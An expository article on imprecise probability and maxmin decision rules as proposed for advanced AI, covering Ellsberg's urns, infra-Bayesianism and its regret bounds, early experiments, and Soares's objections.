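# The debate over imprecise probability and maxmin decision rules for advanced AI

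## Sets of probabilities, the maxmin rule and infra-Bayesianism

Imprecise probability represents a belief with a set or range of probabilities instead of one number. For example, a forecaster might put the chance of rain tomorrow between 20 and 40 per cent and decline to name a figure inside that range. Economists and statisticians have studied the idea since the middle of the twentieth century. More recently, a few researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people want them to, have argued that an advanced AI should hold some of its beliefs in this form and act on them cautiously, by picking the option with the best worst case. Others reply that the caution is misplaced, that it leaves an agent open to exploitation, or that any sufficiently capable agent will reason with ordinary probabilities anyway.

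### Expected utility with one prior

Both camps start from expected utility theory. An agent has to choose among actions without knowing which of several states the world is in. It gives each state a probability, and it gives each pairing of an action with a state a number, the utility, for how good the result would be. The expected utility of an action is the average of its utilities, with each state weighted by its probability. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, writes the resulting choice as

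$$a^* = \arg\max_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_{b\sim\zeta}\,[\,r(a,b)\,]$$

where $a$ ranges over actions, $b$ over states, $r(a,b)$ is the utility, and $\zeta$ is the agent's probability distribution over states, its prior. An agent that chooses like this, and revises $\zeta$ by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in, is a precise Bayesian. "Precise" here means only that every event gets one number. The number may be badly wrong.

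Expected utility maximisation owes much of its standing to a theorem that the statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1954. He showed that anyone whose preferences among bets satisfy seven axioms behaves as if they had a single prior and maximised expected utility by it. The prior is derived from the preferences rather than assumed. The axiom that matters most here is usually called the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, if two bets pay the same amount when some event happens, the size of that shared payment should not affect which bet a person prefers.

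### Knight's distinction and Ellsberg's urn

Decades before Savage, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from records, as with insurance. He used "uncertainty" for cases where they do not know this, generally because the situation is too unusual to belong to any such group. A single prior represents both in the same way. "Knightian uncertainty" now means uncertainty to which an agent assigns no single probability.

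Knight did not conclude that people should decide differently under the two kinds of uncertainty. He wrote that the difference has no effect on conduct in a one-off decision, because a person turns an opinion into something like "a successes in b trials" and feels about it as about any other odds. He added that few decisions are really one-off, except those that stake a whole fortune or a life. So the distinction alone does not justify a new decision rule. To justify one, we would also have to show that sensible people treat the two kinds of uncertainty differently when they choose.

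Daniel Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that they do. His best-known case uses one urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red. The other sixty are black or yellow, in a proportion that the player does not know. The player draws one ball and faces two choices:

- 100 dollars if the ball is red, or 100 dollars if it is black;
- 100 dollars if the ball is red or yellow, or 100 dollars if it is black or yellow.

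The most common answers are red in the first choice and black-or-yellow in the second. Each looks reasonable because it picks the bet with known odds (30 in 90, then 60 in 90), but no single prior produces both. Preferring red to black means $P(\text{red}) > P(\text{black})$. Preferring black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow means $P(\text{black}) + P(\text{yellow}) > P(\text{red}) + P(\text{yellow})$, which simplifies to $P(\text{black}) > P(\text{red})$. The pattern also violates the sure-thing principle, because the second pair of bets is the first pair with 100 dollars added to both bets if the ball is yellow.

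Ellsberg argued that this behaviour is "deliberate and orderly" rather than confused, and that many reasonable people do not even wish to conform to the axioms in such cases. He tried the bets on leading theorists of the day. Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu chose as the axioms require, while Savage did not, and stuck to his choices on reflection. However, a precise Bayesian could make both choices without contradiction if they suspected that the person running the game fills the urn to beat whichever bet is on offer, since the urn's contents would then differ between the two choices. The behaviour is therefore puzzling only in people who believe that the contents are the same for both.

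### Credal sets and the maxmin rule

The natural fix is to let the agent keep every distribution that fits what it knows. In Ellsberg's urn, the chance of red is exactly 1/3, and the chance of black can be anything from 0 to 2/3. Such a set is a credal set if it is closed (includes its boundary) and convex (includes every mixture of its members). These two conditions don't affect decisions under the rule below because, as Kosoy points out, adding the boundary and the mixtures never changes the lowest expected utility of any action.

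A set of distributions gives each action a range of expected utilities, so the agent needs some way to choose between ranges. The maxmin rule compares their lower ends. Writing $\kappa$ for the credal set,

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a}\; \min_{\nu\in\kappa}\; \mathbb{E}_{b\sim\nu}\,[\,r(a,b)\,]$$

The maxmin rule gives the common answers on Ellsberg's urn, which are to bet on red over black and on black-or-yellow over red-or-yellow. With utility counted in dollars, red is worth 33.33 whatever the mix of black and yellow balls, while black is worth 0 in the worst case, where there are no black balls. Black-or-yellow is worth 66.67 whatever the mix, while red-or-yellow is worth 33.33 in the worst case, where there are no yellow balls.

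Suppose an agent knows only that a coin's chance of heads, $p$, lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Someone offers it a ticket that costs 0.50 and pays 1.10 on heads, so buying the ticket has an expected value of $1.10p - 0.50$. The worst case is $p = 0.4$, which gives $0.4 \times 1.10 - 0.50 = -0.06$. Refusing is worth 0, so a maxmin agent refuses. A precise Bayesian who settles on $p = 0.5$ values the same purchase at $+0.05$ and accepts. The maxmin agent would pay at most 0.44 for the ticket and would want at least 0.66 to sell one, because the seller's worst case is $p = 0.6$. Between those two prices it does not trade. The precise Bayesian has a single price of 0.55 for both buying and selling.

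The agent's caution depends entirely on the width of the set, which the rule does not specify. Kosoy works through Ellsberg's other example, an urn with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. If the chance of red runs from $\tfrac12 - t$ to $\tfrac12 + t$, a ticket that pays 100 dollars on red is worth $100(\tfrac12 - t)$ dollars to the agent, and so is a ticket on black. When $t$ is small, each ticket is worth slightly less than the 50 dollars it would be worth with a fair urn. When $t = \tfrac12$, the agent rules nothing out and each ticket is worth nothing.

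The economists Itzhak Gilboa and Schmeidler gave the maxmin rule its axioms in 1989, doing for it roughly what Savage had done for expected utility. They weakened the independence axiom, which requires that a person who prefers $f$ to $g$ keep that preference when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with any third option. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third option pays the same in every state, because mixing in an option whose payoff varies can hedge against Knightian uncertainty. For example, suppose a player tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to back in the urn of unknown red and black balls. The chance of winning is one half whatever the urn holds, so the gamble is worth 50 dollars in the worst case, more than a ticket on either colour alone. Mixing in a constant option cannot cancel the uncertainty in this way. From the weakened axiom and the others (one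 of which has the agent welcome such hedges), they derived a convex set of priors and showed that the person's preferences determine it uniquely.

Ellsberg's own rule was less pessimistic than maxmin. It took a weighted average of an action's expected utility under the agent's best-guess distribution and its lowest expected utility over the set. Maxmin is the extreme case, where the best guess gets no weight. Ellsberg wrote that people facing his urns act as if the worst outcomes were "somewhat more likely" than their best estimates imply, without actually expecting the worst.

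### Infra-Bayesianism

Kosoy and Alexander Appel brought these ideas to AI in 2020 with infra-Bayesianism. It is a theory of reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, observes, collects rewards and learns from the results. Kosoy told Daniel Filan, host of the AI research podcast AXRP, that the main novelty was connecting imprecise probability to reinforcement learning. They developed the theory because the real world is too complex to appear among the hypotheses of any agent living in it, so an agent can at best get parts of it right.

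An infra-Bayesian hypothesis, or law, therefore constrains some features of the environment and leaves the rest open. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, the first post in the series by Appel (writing as Diffractor) and Kosoy, gives an example in which the world is an endless string of bits and the law is that every even-numbered bit is 0. As a credal set, this law contains every distribution that makes the even-numbered bits 0 with certainty, however the odd-numbered bits behave. An agent that believed the law would pay nearly a dollar for a ticket worth a dollar if the next even-numbered bit is 0. It would pay nothing for a ticket on an odd-numbered bit, whether the ticket was for a 0 or a 1.

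Filan asked Kosoy why the agent shouldn't average over all the distributions in the set, as a precise Bayesian would. She answered that the average is itself a single distribution, so it gives definite predictions about the odd-numbered bits, which may follow a pattern that the agent could not compute.

Kosoy gives a more everyday example, a model of traffic lights. Residents of a neighbourhood drive either to the beach or to the cinema. The planner assumes that the average total number of trips is fixed and that it can learn this number from experience. It makes no assumption about how the trips divide between the two roads, since that depends on the weather, the films and perhaps the lights themselves. Each hypothesis therefore specifies a different average total but not how the trips divide. In the worst case, all the drivers take whichever road has the longer wait at its red light, so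 a planner who follows the maxmin rule will set the lights to make the average wait the same on both roads.

Kosoy and Appel use the name Murphy for an imagined opponent that knows the agent's policy, meaning its full plan for what to do after every possible history, and picks the worst environment for that policy that a law allows. This treats each decision as a game against Murphy, but it does not require believing that the world is hostile. If the world is not hostile, the agent does at least as well as in the worst case, and usually better.

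Murphy does not get to choose the law, and this is where infra-Bayesianism parts from plain maxmin. The agent holds an ordinary prior over many laws and takes the worst case only within each one. The value of a policy $\pi$ is

$$V(\pi) \;=\; \sum_i \zeta_i \,\min_{\mu\in\Lambda_i}\, \mathbb{E}_{\mu,\pi}[U]$$

where $\Lambda_i$ is the $i$-th law, $\zeta_i$ is the agent's probability for it, $\mu$ is an environment that the law allows, and $U$ is the utility of the history that results. If every law allows exactly one environment, there is nothing for Murphy to choose and the formula gives a precise Bayesian. With only one law in the sum, it gives plain maxmin.

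The outer layer can change whether the agent accepts the earlier coin bet. Suppose the agent gives probability 0.8 to the law that the coin is fair, and 0.2 to the law that its chance of heads lies anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. The bet is worth $+0.05$ under the first law and, in the worst case, $-0.06$ under the second. Its value is $0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times (-0.06) = +0.028$, so the agent accepts. An agent using plain maxmin over everything that either law allows would still value the bet at $-0.06$ and refuse it. The infra-Bayesian agent refuses only if it gives the vaguer law a probability above 5/11, or about 45 per cent.

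There is another way to look at the same sum. Kosoy explained to Filan that one can pick a distribution from each law, average the picks using the prior, and collect every average that results into a single credal set. Here that set is the range from 0.48 to 0.52, and its worst case is $0.48 \times 1.10 - 0.50 = +0.028$, the same as before. So at the moment of choice an infra-Bayesian agent is a maxmin agent after all, with a narrower set than it would have if it ignored how probable each law is. The layers matter more over time. As observations arrive the agent can shift its probability from one law to another, and Kosoy's claim is that if the real world obeys one of the laws, the agent will learn this and exploit it, which is what the theory's regret guarantees are meant to establish. (The full theory also replaces credal sets with somewhat richer objects, so that the agent still wants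 to follow its plan after it has learned something.)

### What is in dispute

People who argue about imprecise probability and maxmin rules are often answering different questions. One is whether beliefs should be imprecise at all. Someone can accept that the evidence about a coin only narrows its probability of heads to between 0.4 and 0.6, and still think that a rational agent must settle on a single number before it bets.

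Credal sets are compatible with several decision rules, so an objection to maxmin need not be an objection to sets of probabilities. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed taking a weighted average of the best and worst expected values in the set. With equal weights, the coin bet is worth $+0.05$, the same value the precise Bayesian gave it. A more permissive rule forbids an option only if some other option does better under every distribution in the set. Under this rule, the agent may take or refuse the coin bet, because its expected value ranges from $-0.06$ to $+0.16$ and refusing is worth 0.

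Kosoy and Appel defend both sets of probabilities and the maxmin rule. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, have been prominent defenders of ordinary expected utility. Anthony DiGiovanni accepts imprecise beliefs but does not adopt the maxmin rule.

The remaining question is whether advanced AI will in fact reason with sets of probabilities and worst cases. Yudkowsky has long argued that the pressure to avoid wasteful choices pushes capable agents towards expected utility maximisation, and the philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes the theorems usually cited for this. Kosoy's case for infra-Bayesianism depends less on the answer. One reason she gave Filan is that anyone who wants to prove an AI system aligned, within some mathematical model, will need a theory that still works when none of the system's hypotheses is exactly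 true. That would be a reason to build an infra-Bayesian agent on purpose, even if ordinary training never produced one.

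## The case for: acting well when no hypothesis is exactly true

Kosoy said on AXRP (2021) that infra-Bayesianism is meant to solve the problem of non-realizability, where the true environment is not among the agent's hypotheses. The usual guarantees for a precise Bayesian assume that the hypotheses include the true environment. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the best known of these guarantees in 1962. If the prior gives the true environment any positive probability, the agent's predictions about what happens under its own policy converge to the true probabilities, though its beliefs about actions it never takes can stay wrong. The theorem gives no guarantee when the prior gives the true environment zero probability.

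Defenders of infra-Bayesianism think that an agent acting in the physical world never has an exactly true hypothesis among those it considers. Appel and Kosoy (2025) argue in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that any family of hypotheses containing an exact description of physical law would be intractably large. The world the agent is trying to predict also includes the agent itself and other agents. Two agents cannot each have a perfect model of the other, because each would then have a perfect model of itself and could look up its own predicted action and do the opposite.

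### When the prior leaves out the truth

Suppose an agent watches a coin and assumes that the flips are independent, with a fixed bias that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Bayes' rule then gives Laplace's rule of succession: after $h$ heads in $N$ flips, the chance that the next flip is heads is

$$\frac{h+1}{N+2}$$

If the coin has a fixed bias, the forecast converges to it. If the coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, the assumption of a fixed bias is false, but the forecast still settles at 1/2, which predicts as well as any fixed bias can.

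Now suppose the coin gives 1 head, then 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails, and so on, doubling each time. After the block of 16 heads, there have been 21 heads in 31 flips, so the rule gives heads a probability of 22/33, or 2/3. The next 32 flips are all tails. After those, the rule gives tails a probability of 43/65, again about 2/3, and the next 64 flips are all heads. At the end of every block, the rule gives a probability of about 2/3 to the outcome that won't occur in the next block, so the forecast never settles.

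The agent's flip-by-flip forecasts are not disastrous, because the rule favours the wrong side for only the first third of each block. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) notes that classical theory does offer guarantees when no hypothesis is true. They ensure that the agent's forecasts are eventually about as good as those of any hypothesis it considered, but they usually cover only short-term forecasts. With the doubling coin, the agent's serious errors are in forecasts over longer stretches. After 31 flips, it gives a probability of about 90 per cent that most of the next 32 will be heads. After 127 flips, it is over 99 per cent sure that most of the next 128 will be heads, but all of them are tails.

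One could reply that a learner does not need to simulate its environment exactly, because the difficulty of a learning problem depends on the complexity of the whole hypothesis class, not on how much computation any single hypothesis takes. Kosoy accepts this but thinks it makes little difference, because outside contrived examples, feasibly learnable classes rarely contain hypotheses that are infeasible to evaluate. A useful class would have to contain an exact description of the universe, be feasible for an agent to learn, and be something people can write down without already knowing everything about the universe. She finds it extremely implausible that any class meets all three conditions.

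That seems right about exact descriptions, but a Bayesian without one won't necessarily do badly, since a broad enough prior may pick up the regularities that matter. Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane proved in 2011 that a version of Solomonoff induction, which uses a prior over all computable sequences and favours simple ones, learns to predict the even-numbered bits in the earlier example, even if no computer could produce the odd-numbered ones. They left open whether it would also learn to predict the even-numbered bits if each were 0 only 80 per cent of the time, independently of the rest. Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, so an actual agent can't use it, but the result shows that a precise Bayesian can still learn some regularities despite non-realizability.

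### What a law can guarantee

Because laws are only partial descriptions, several can be true of the same world. In the 2017 paper, Kosoy proved a counterpart of the Blackwell–Dubins theorem for such partial hypotheses. Given any countable list of them, there is a forecaster whose predictions converge to every hypothesis on the list that is true of the environment, whatever else the environment does. For example, if each odd-numbered observation copies the one before it, the probability that the forecaster assigns to the copying approaches 1.

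The proof uses an imaginary betting market. Each partial hypothesis gets a set of gamblers whose bets are sure to be profitable if the hypothesis is true, and the forecaster sets its odds so that the gamblers as a whole never make a net profit. If the odds kept departing from a true hypothesis, its gamblers would win without limit, which the forecaster's choice of odds prevents. The convergence is weaker than in the Bayesian theorem, and roughly, you have to choose in advance how far ahead the forecasts must be reliable. The forecaster announces a single ordinary distribution at every step, so the theorem supports imprecise hypotheses but not the view that an agent's forecasts must be imprecise too.

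For an agent that acts as well as predicts, the corresponding guarantee concerns regret. In the notation used earlier, the regret of a policy $\pi$ under a law $\Lambda$ is

$$R(\pi,\Lambda)\;=\;\max_{\pi^*}\min_{\mu\in\Lambda}\mathbb{E}_{\mu,\pi^*}[U]\;-\;\min_{\mu\in\Lambda}\mathbb{E}_{\mu,\pi}[U]$$

The first term is the most that any policy could guarantee if the agent knew the law from the start. The second is what $\pi$ guarantees. When the law allows only one environment, their difference is the ordinary regret of classical learning theory.

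A class of laws is learnable if some way of choosing policies makes the regret under every law in the class shrink towards zero as the agent grows more patient, meaning that it discounts future rewards less and less. A patient agent can explore for a long time without losing much value overall. If the environment obeys a law in the class, an agent that learns the class ends up doing about as well as any agent could guarantee under that law, or better, and it doesn't have to identify the one true law to do so. If a countable class is learnable, an agent that gives every law in it some prior probability and maximises the infra-Bayesian value $V(\pi)$ will learn it.

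This example shows what laws add. At each step, an agent chooses X or Y, losing nothing for X and 1 for Y. It then sees a bit, and loses another 10 if the bit is 1. Its choices don't affect the bits, so it should always choose X. Bit $n$ is 1 if $n$ is square-free, meaning not divisible by 4, 9, 25 or any other square above 1, and 0 otherwise. No finite-state machine produces this sequence.

Suppose the agent's hypotheses are all the finite-state environments in which it can get from any state to any other. A foolish policy plays Y until the bits first deviate from the square-free pattern, then plays X forever. Under every hypothesis, a long match is vanishingly unlikely, so the policy has low regret and is consistent with the classical guarantee. In the actual world, the bits always match the pattern, so the agent plays Y forever.

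The class can also include the law that every fourth and every ninth bit is 0 and the rest are unconstrained, which a finite-state machine can express. Under this law, Murphy can set at most two thirds of the bits to 1, so an agent that always plays X loses at most 6.67 per turn on average. Against the foolish policy, Murphy can produce the square-free sequence, which obeys the law and has 1s in about 60.8 per cent of its bits. The agent then loses 6.08 per turn from the bits and another 1 from playing Y, a total of 7.08. The policy's regret is therefore at least 0.41 per turn, however patient the agent is, so no policy that learns a class that includes this law can behave this way.

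The law rules out the failure only because it is a close enough approximation. If the agent lost more than about 17 for each 1, instead of 10, Murphy would do better to set every unconstrained bit to 1 than to lure the agent into playing Y, and the foolish policy would again satisfy the guarantee. A finer law that also fixed every twenty-fifth bit would rule that policy out as long as the agent lost no more than about 31 for each 1. Nobody has shown that a class of laws small enough for an agent to learn would approximate the real world closely enough in this sense. The same gap gives rise to the hot stove problem, one of the main objections to the theory.

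The example also compares the guarantees for each kind of agent, not how the agents would behave. A precise Bayesian that knew its actions had no effect on the bits, and gave every finite string of bits some probability, would never play Y, because Y is worse whatever the bits turn out to be. It could play Y if it suspected that its actions affected the bits. With a sufficiently odd prior, it might see a message in the bits, in Morse code, that playing Y will bring a long run of 0s, and keep believing the message each time it turned out to be false. But an infra-Bayesian agent with an equally odd prior over laws can make the same mistake.

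### How fast an agent can learn a law

Learnability says nothing about speed. For that, the theory needs bounds on how regret grows with time. Kosoy proved one in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, for problems like the traffic lights, where the agent makes the same kind of choice every round and only its knowledge carries over. After $N$ rounds the total regret is at most

$$\tilde{O}\!\left(R\,S^{-1}D_Z^{2}\,D_W^{5/6}\sqrt{N}\;+\;D_Z^{2}\,C\right)$$

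where $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms. $D_Z$ is the dimension of the space of hypotheses, $D_W$ is the number of linear conditions that each hypothesis places on the average outcome, and $C$ is the range of the reward. $R$ and $S$ describe the geometry of the problem. Because the total grows with the square root of $N$, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. The number of available actions does not appear in the bound and can be infinite.

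The algorithm behind the bound uses maxmin to evaluate actions within each hypothesis, but it is optimistic about which hypothesis holds. It keeps a list of the hypotheses that the data have not ruled out, picks the one with the highest guaranteed reward, and plays the best worst-case action for that hypothesis until it has learned enough to shorten the list.

The assumptions are demanding. Each hypothesis may restrict only the average outcome, and only through linear equations. The hypotheses must also fit into a low-dimensional linear family, and the reward must be a convex function of the outcome that is not too steep. The traffic model satisfies these conditions because it fixes the average total number of trips exactly. The earlier law that a coin's chance of heads lies between 0.4 and 0.6 is an inequality, so the bound doesn't apply to it as it stands. A better proof couldn't extend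 the bound to all inequality laws, because Kosoy gives families of them in $D$ dimensions for which regret must grow roughly as fast as $N^{(D-3)/(D-1)}$. With 21 dimensions that is $N^{0.9}$, so the average regret per round falls very slowly.

Appel and Kosoy have a more general theorem, which does not assume linear structure. For a class of laws $\mathcal H$ and $T$ rounds, their algorithm satisfies

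$$\mathrm{Regret}\;\le\;2T\,\mathrm{dec}_{\varepsilon}(\mathcal H)\;+\;\alpha(T,\delta)\;+\;2T\delta,\qquad \varepsilon=\sqrt{\beta(T,\delta)/T}$$

The algorithm keeps a running estimate of how the environment behaves. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the total inaccuracy of the estimates, measured against a true law, is at most $\beta$, and their total overestimate of the reward is at most $\alpha$. The quantity $\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon$, a version of the decision-estimation coefficient from learning theory, measures how much reward the agent may have to give up because it cannot yet distinguish some laws from its current estimate. If $\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon$ falls as a power of $\varepsilon$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ grow more slowly than $T$, average regret goes to zero. For a finite class, $\beta$ grows only with the logarithm of the number of laws, much as in ordinary Bayesian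 updating.

Appel and Kosoy then apply the theorem to episodic reinforcement learning. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T$ episodes of $H$ steps each, regret is at most $\tilde O(\sqrt{H^2S^3AT})$. The earlier bound for this setting grew as $T^{2/3}$. The new bound assumes that the law allows at least one behaviour that keeps the expected reward over the rest of an episode to 1 or less, whatever the agent does. Under this assumption regret cannot exceed 1 per episode, so the bound is informative only when $T$ is larger than about $H^2S^3A$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 400,000 episodes for a toy problem with ten states, four actions and ten steps per episode. The algorithm is also not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one can match its dependence on $T$.

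All these bounds measure regret against the best guaranteed reward. Work on adversarial environments usually uses a higher standard, the best fixed choice in hindsight. In reinforcement learning of this kind, however, regret by that standard can grow exponentially with the length of an episode. An agent with low regret under every law in its class still earns on average at least about as much as the most favourable true law in the class guarantees. Suppose someone repeatedly offers the 0.50 ticket that pays 1.10 on heads, and the coin's chance of heads is always 0.6. If the agent's class contains that exact law as well as the vague one, the agent will learn to buy the ticket and average about 0.16 a time, but if the class contains only the vague law, the agent can refuse every time and have no regret.

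None of this covers irreversible mistakes. Suppose that in one possible world, choosing X on the first move leads to permanent bliss and anything else leads to permanent misery, while in another the outcomes are reversed. No policy has low regret in both worlds, whether the theory is classical or infra-Bayesian. The bounds avoid this problem by assuming that every round or episode starts afresh, and the learnability results for finite-state laws assume that the agent can always return to its earlier state. This is a serious limitation for a theory meant to help with AI safety, because the mistakes that worry people most are irreversible.

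### The first experiments

In May 2026, researchers published the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent. It handles problems with a finite number of outcomes and no state that carries over between rounds. They first checked that it behaves exactly like a precise Bayesian agent when its hypotheses are precise. The two agents' results matched in four simple two-armed bandits, which are repeated choices between two options with unknown payoffs.

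Their next test used two arms whose chances of paying out could change every round, perhaps adversarially, within known limits: 0.3 to 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 to 0.8 for arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled arm 2 because its lowest possible chance of paying out is higher. At worst, this earns an average of 0.3 less per round than pulling arm 1. The researchers compared this agent with Bayesians that were certain of one extreme combination of payout chances. Those that expected arm 1 to be better always pulled it, which can earn an average of up to 0.5 less per round than pulling arm 2. But the researchers acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the allowed range would also choose arm 2. The result therefore shows how much a Bayesian's choice can depend on its prior, but not that a sensible prior would do worse than a credal set.

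They also ran Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts 10 dollars in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave behind a second box containing 1 dollar. The agent chose optimally, taking only the closed box when the predictor's accuracy was above 0.55 and both boxes when it was below. It knew the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, so the test involved no learning and no choice by Murphy. The agent succeeded because its model let the environment depend on its policy, and an expected utility maximiser could use the same model.

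The last experiment comes closest to a safety problem. One of two arms gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of a catastrophic reward of −1000, which is absent in a safe world. The infra-Bayesian agent had an ordinary prior over which arm was which, but it did not assign a probability to the world being risky and instead assumed the worst case. The Bayesian agents were either greedy, always pulling the arm with the higher expected reward, or used Thompson sampling, which draws a hypothesis at random from the agent's current beliefs and acts as if it were true.

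| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Prior on risky | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 0.99 | Greedy Bayesian | 0.99 | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 0.99 | Thompson sampling | 0.99 | 0.075 | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 0.99 | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 0.650 | 609.6 | 960 |
| 0.99 | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 0.645 | 595.2 | 950.4 |
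| 0.01 | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0.000 | 39.6 | 40 |
| 0.01 | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 0.01 | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 0.015 | 1.6 | 6.8 |

When nearly all worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent did far better than the Bayesians that had expected safety, and exactly as well as the greedy Bayesian with the correct prior. When nearly all worlds were safe, it did much worse than either Bayesian. Once it had worked out which arm gave the higher reward, it avoided that arm in case it was the trap, so it never learned that the arm was harmless.

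The figures make it possible to work out how much probability a Bayesian would have needed to put on danger. They fit runs of 100 rounds and a catastrophe chance of 0.01 per pull. In a risky world, a pull of the trapped arm is then worth $0.7 - 0.01\times 1000 = -9.3$ on average, against 0.3 for the other arm, which is a loss of 9.6. In a safe world, the better arm gains 0.4 per pull. A greedy Bayesian that has identified the arms, and gives probability $q$ to the world being risky, will avoid the better-paying one if

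$$9.6\,q \;>\; 0.4\,(1-q), \qquad\text{that is, if } q > 0.04$$

The Bayesian that failed started with a prior of 0.01 in a setting where 99 per cent of worlds were risky. A prior of 0.5, or even 0.1, would have been well above the threshold and given it good reason to avoid the trap.

The experiment shows that a badly overconfident prior is dangerous and that a wide credal set protects against it. But if the designers had given the infra-Bayesian agent a range of 0 to 0.02 for the chance of a risky world, its worst case would have been 0.02, and it would have pulled the trapped arm just as the overconfident Bayesian did. The real benefit of imprecision was that nobody had to supply a number, and the drawback was that the agent did worse in the safe worlds.

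The experiment also does not test the main argument for infra-Bayesianism, because the truth was always among the Bayesian's hypotheses. Even the overconfident Bayesian gave it a probability of 0.01. That agent's results look like ordinary Bayesian learning, in which the agent keeps pulling the trapped arm until the first catastrophe and then stops. The chance of at least one catastrophe in 100 pulls is 0.63, close to the observed rate. A test of non-realizability would need an environment that none of the Bayesian's hypotheses describes but that obeys one of the infra-Bayesian agent's laws, as in the square-free example.

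A precise Bayesian agent can also be made wary of catastrophe. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) studies one whose hypotheses allow for a large negative reward, $-L$, even though the true rewards all lie between 0 and 1. Once this agent has seen consistently high rewards, it becomes averse to novel schemes because it has a lot to lose by trying them.

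## The case against: caution that is excessive or misdirected

In *Knightian uncertainty* (2014), Soares argued that the maxmin rule, though often described as cautious, is not cautious in the ordinary sense, because an agent who follows it guards against one part of its uncertainty and gambles freely on the rest. He wrote the essay after talking to someone who said he followed the rule and had preferences that no Bayesian could share.

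### The Game of Drawers

Soares's main example has two boxes, each with two drawers. A player has to pick drawer A or drawer B without knowing which box they face. The payoffs are in dollars:

| | Drawer A | Drawer B |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 99%: lose 1,000; 1%: gain 99,300 (average +3) | gain 2 |
| Box 2 | 99%: lose 1,000; 1%: gain 99,500 (average +5) | gain 10 |

The player trusts the odds inside the drawers but has Knightian uncertainty about the box. If we treat dollars as utility and let the chance of Box 1 be anything from 0 to 1, drawer A is worth 3 in the worst case and drawer B is worth 2. A player who follows the maxmin rule therefore picks drawer A and loses 1,000 dollars 99 per cent of the time. Soares expects most people would take drawer B.

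If $q$ is the probability of Box 1, drawer A is worth $5-2q$ and drawer B is worth $10-8q$, so A is better only when $q > 5/6$. A precise Bayesian who thinks the boxes equally likely values A at 4 and B at 6, and takes B. A maxmin agent takes A whenever its credal set includes a value of $q$ above 5/6, because both drawers are worth less in Box 1 and the agent therefore evaluates them at the highest $q$ in the set.

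The 99 per cent chance of losing 1,000 dollars has little to do with maxmin, though. A precise Bayesian who valued dollars linearly and knew they faced Box 1 would take the same gamble. The example shows, as Soares says, that maxmin adds no protection against risks with known odds, so it won't suit anyone who wants a rule that keeps them out of ruinous bets. But Gilboa and Schmeidler never promised such protection, since their agent treats known odds exactly as an expected utility maximiser does.

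### Where caution belongs

Soares thinks caution belongs in the step from money to utility. He imagines a fair thousand-sided die and two options. One pays him 100 dollars whatever the die shows. The other pays 101 dollars unless the die shows a 1, when he loses 898. The second is worth a tenth of a cent more on average, but he would take the first, because losing 898 dollars would hurt more than the extra dollars would help. If the same numbers were utilities, he would take the second without hesitation, since utilities already include the hurt and any later regret.

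In the same way, he would refuse to pay $1,000,000 for a ticket that returns $2,000,001 if a coin lands heads. He would also refuse the matching ticket on tails, yet he would buy both together for a guaranteed profit of one dollar. The maxmin rule can produce this pattern, but ordinary risk aversion about money explains it just as well.

Putting caution into the utilities cannot account for the common choices in Ellsberg's urn. Every bet there pays either 100 dollars or nothing, so changing the utility of 100 dollars cannot reverse any preference between the bets. Anyone who holds that all sensible caution fits into the utilities must therefore call those choices a mistake. Soares seems willing to do so, since he would play defensively only if he had reason to suspect an adversary and would otherwise bet according to the probabilities.

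Soares also objects to how the rule divides up uncertainty. Nobody can plan for the worst case of everything, because there is always some chance that our understanding of physics is wrong and something terrible is about to happen. Users of the rule therefore have to apply it to only part of their uncertainty, and Soares thinks any such division is arbitrary. In his view, it treats gaps in the agent's knowledge as if they were features of the world. He also argues that if the evidence shows nature to be unbiased, a Bayesian will adjust, while a maxmin agent will play defensively forever and end up poorer as a result.

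### The finished tennis match

Soares describes a tennis match that has already ended. A trusted friend gives the agent a complicated logical sentence that is true if and only if Anabel won, and the agent has not yet worked out whether it is true. The agent might reason that its credence in Anabel's victory should be either 0 or 1, and have Knightian uncertainty about which. Soares points out that it would then refuse to bet on the player of its choice, even at a billion to one.

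He is right for any fixed choice of player. Suppose the stake is one unit of utility. Whether the agent backs Anabel or her opponent, the worst case is that the chosen player lost, and the bet is worth $-1$. Refusing is worth 0.

But the agent can also hedge, as a player can with an urn of unknown red and black balls. It tosses a fair coin and backs Anabel on heads and her opponent on tails. Whoever won, it has an even chance of backing the winner, so the worst-case value is

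$$\tfrac12\times 1{,}000{,}000{,}000 \;-\; \tfrac12\times 1 \;=\; 499{,}999{,}999.5$$

and the agent accepts. With the coin, it will accept any odds better than evens, exactly like a precise Bayesian who gives each player a probability of one half.

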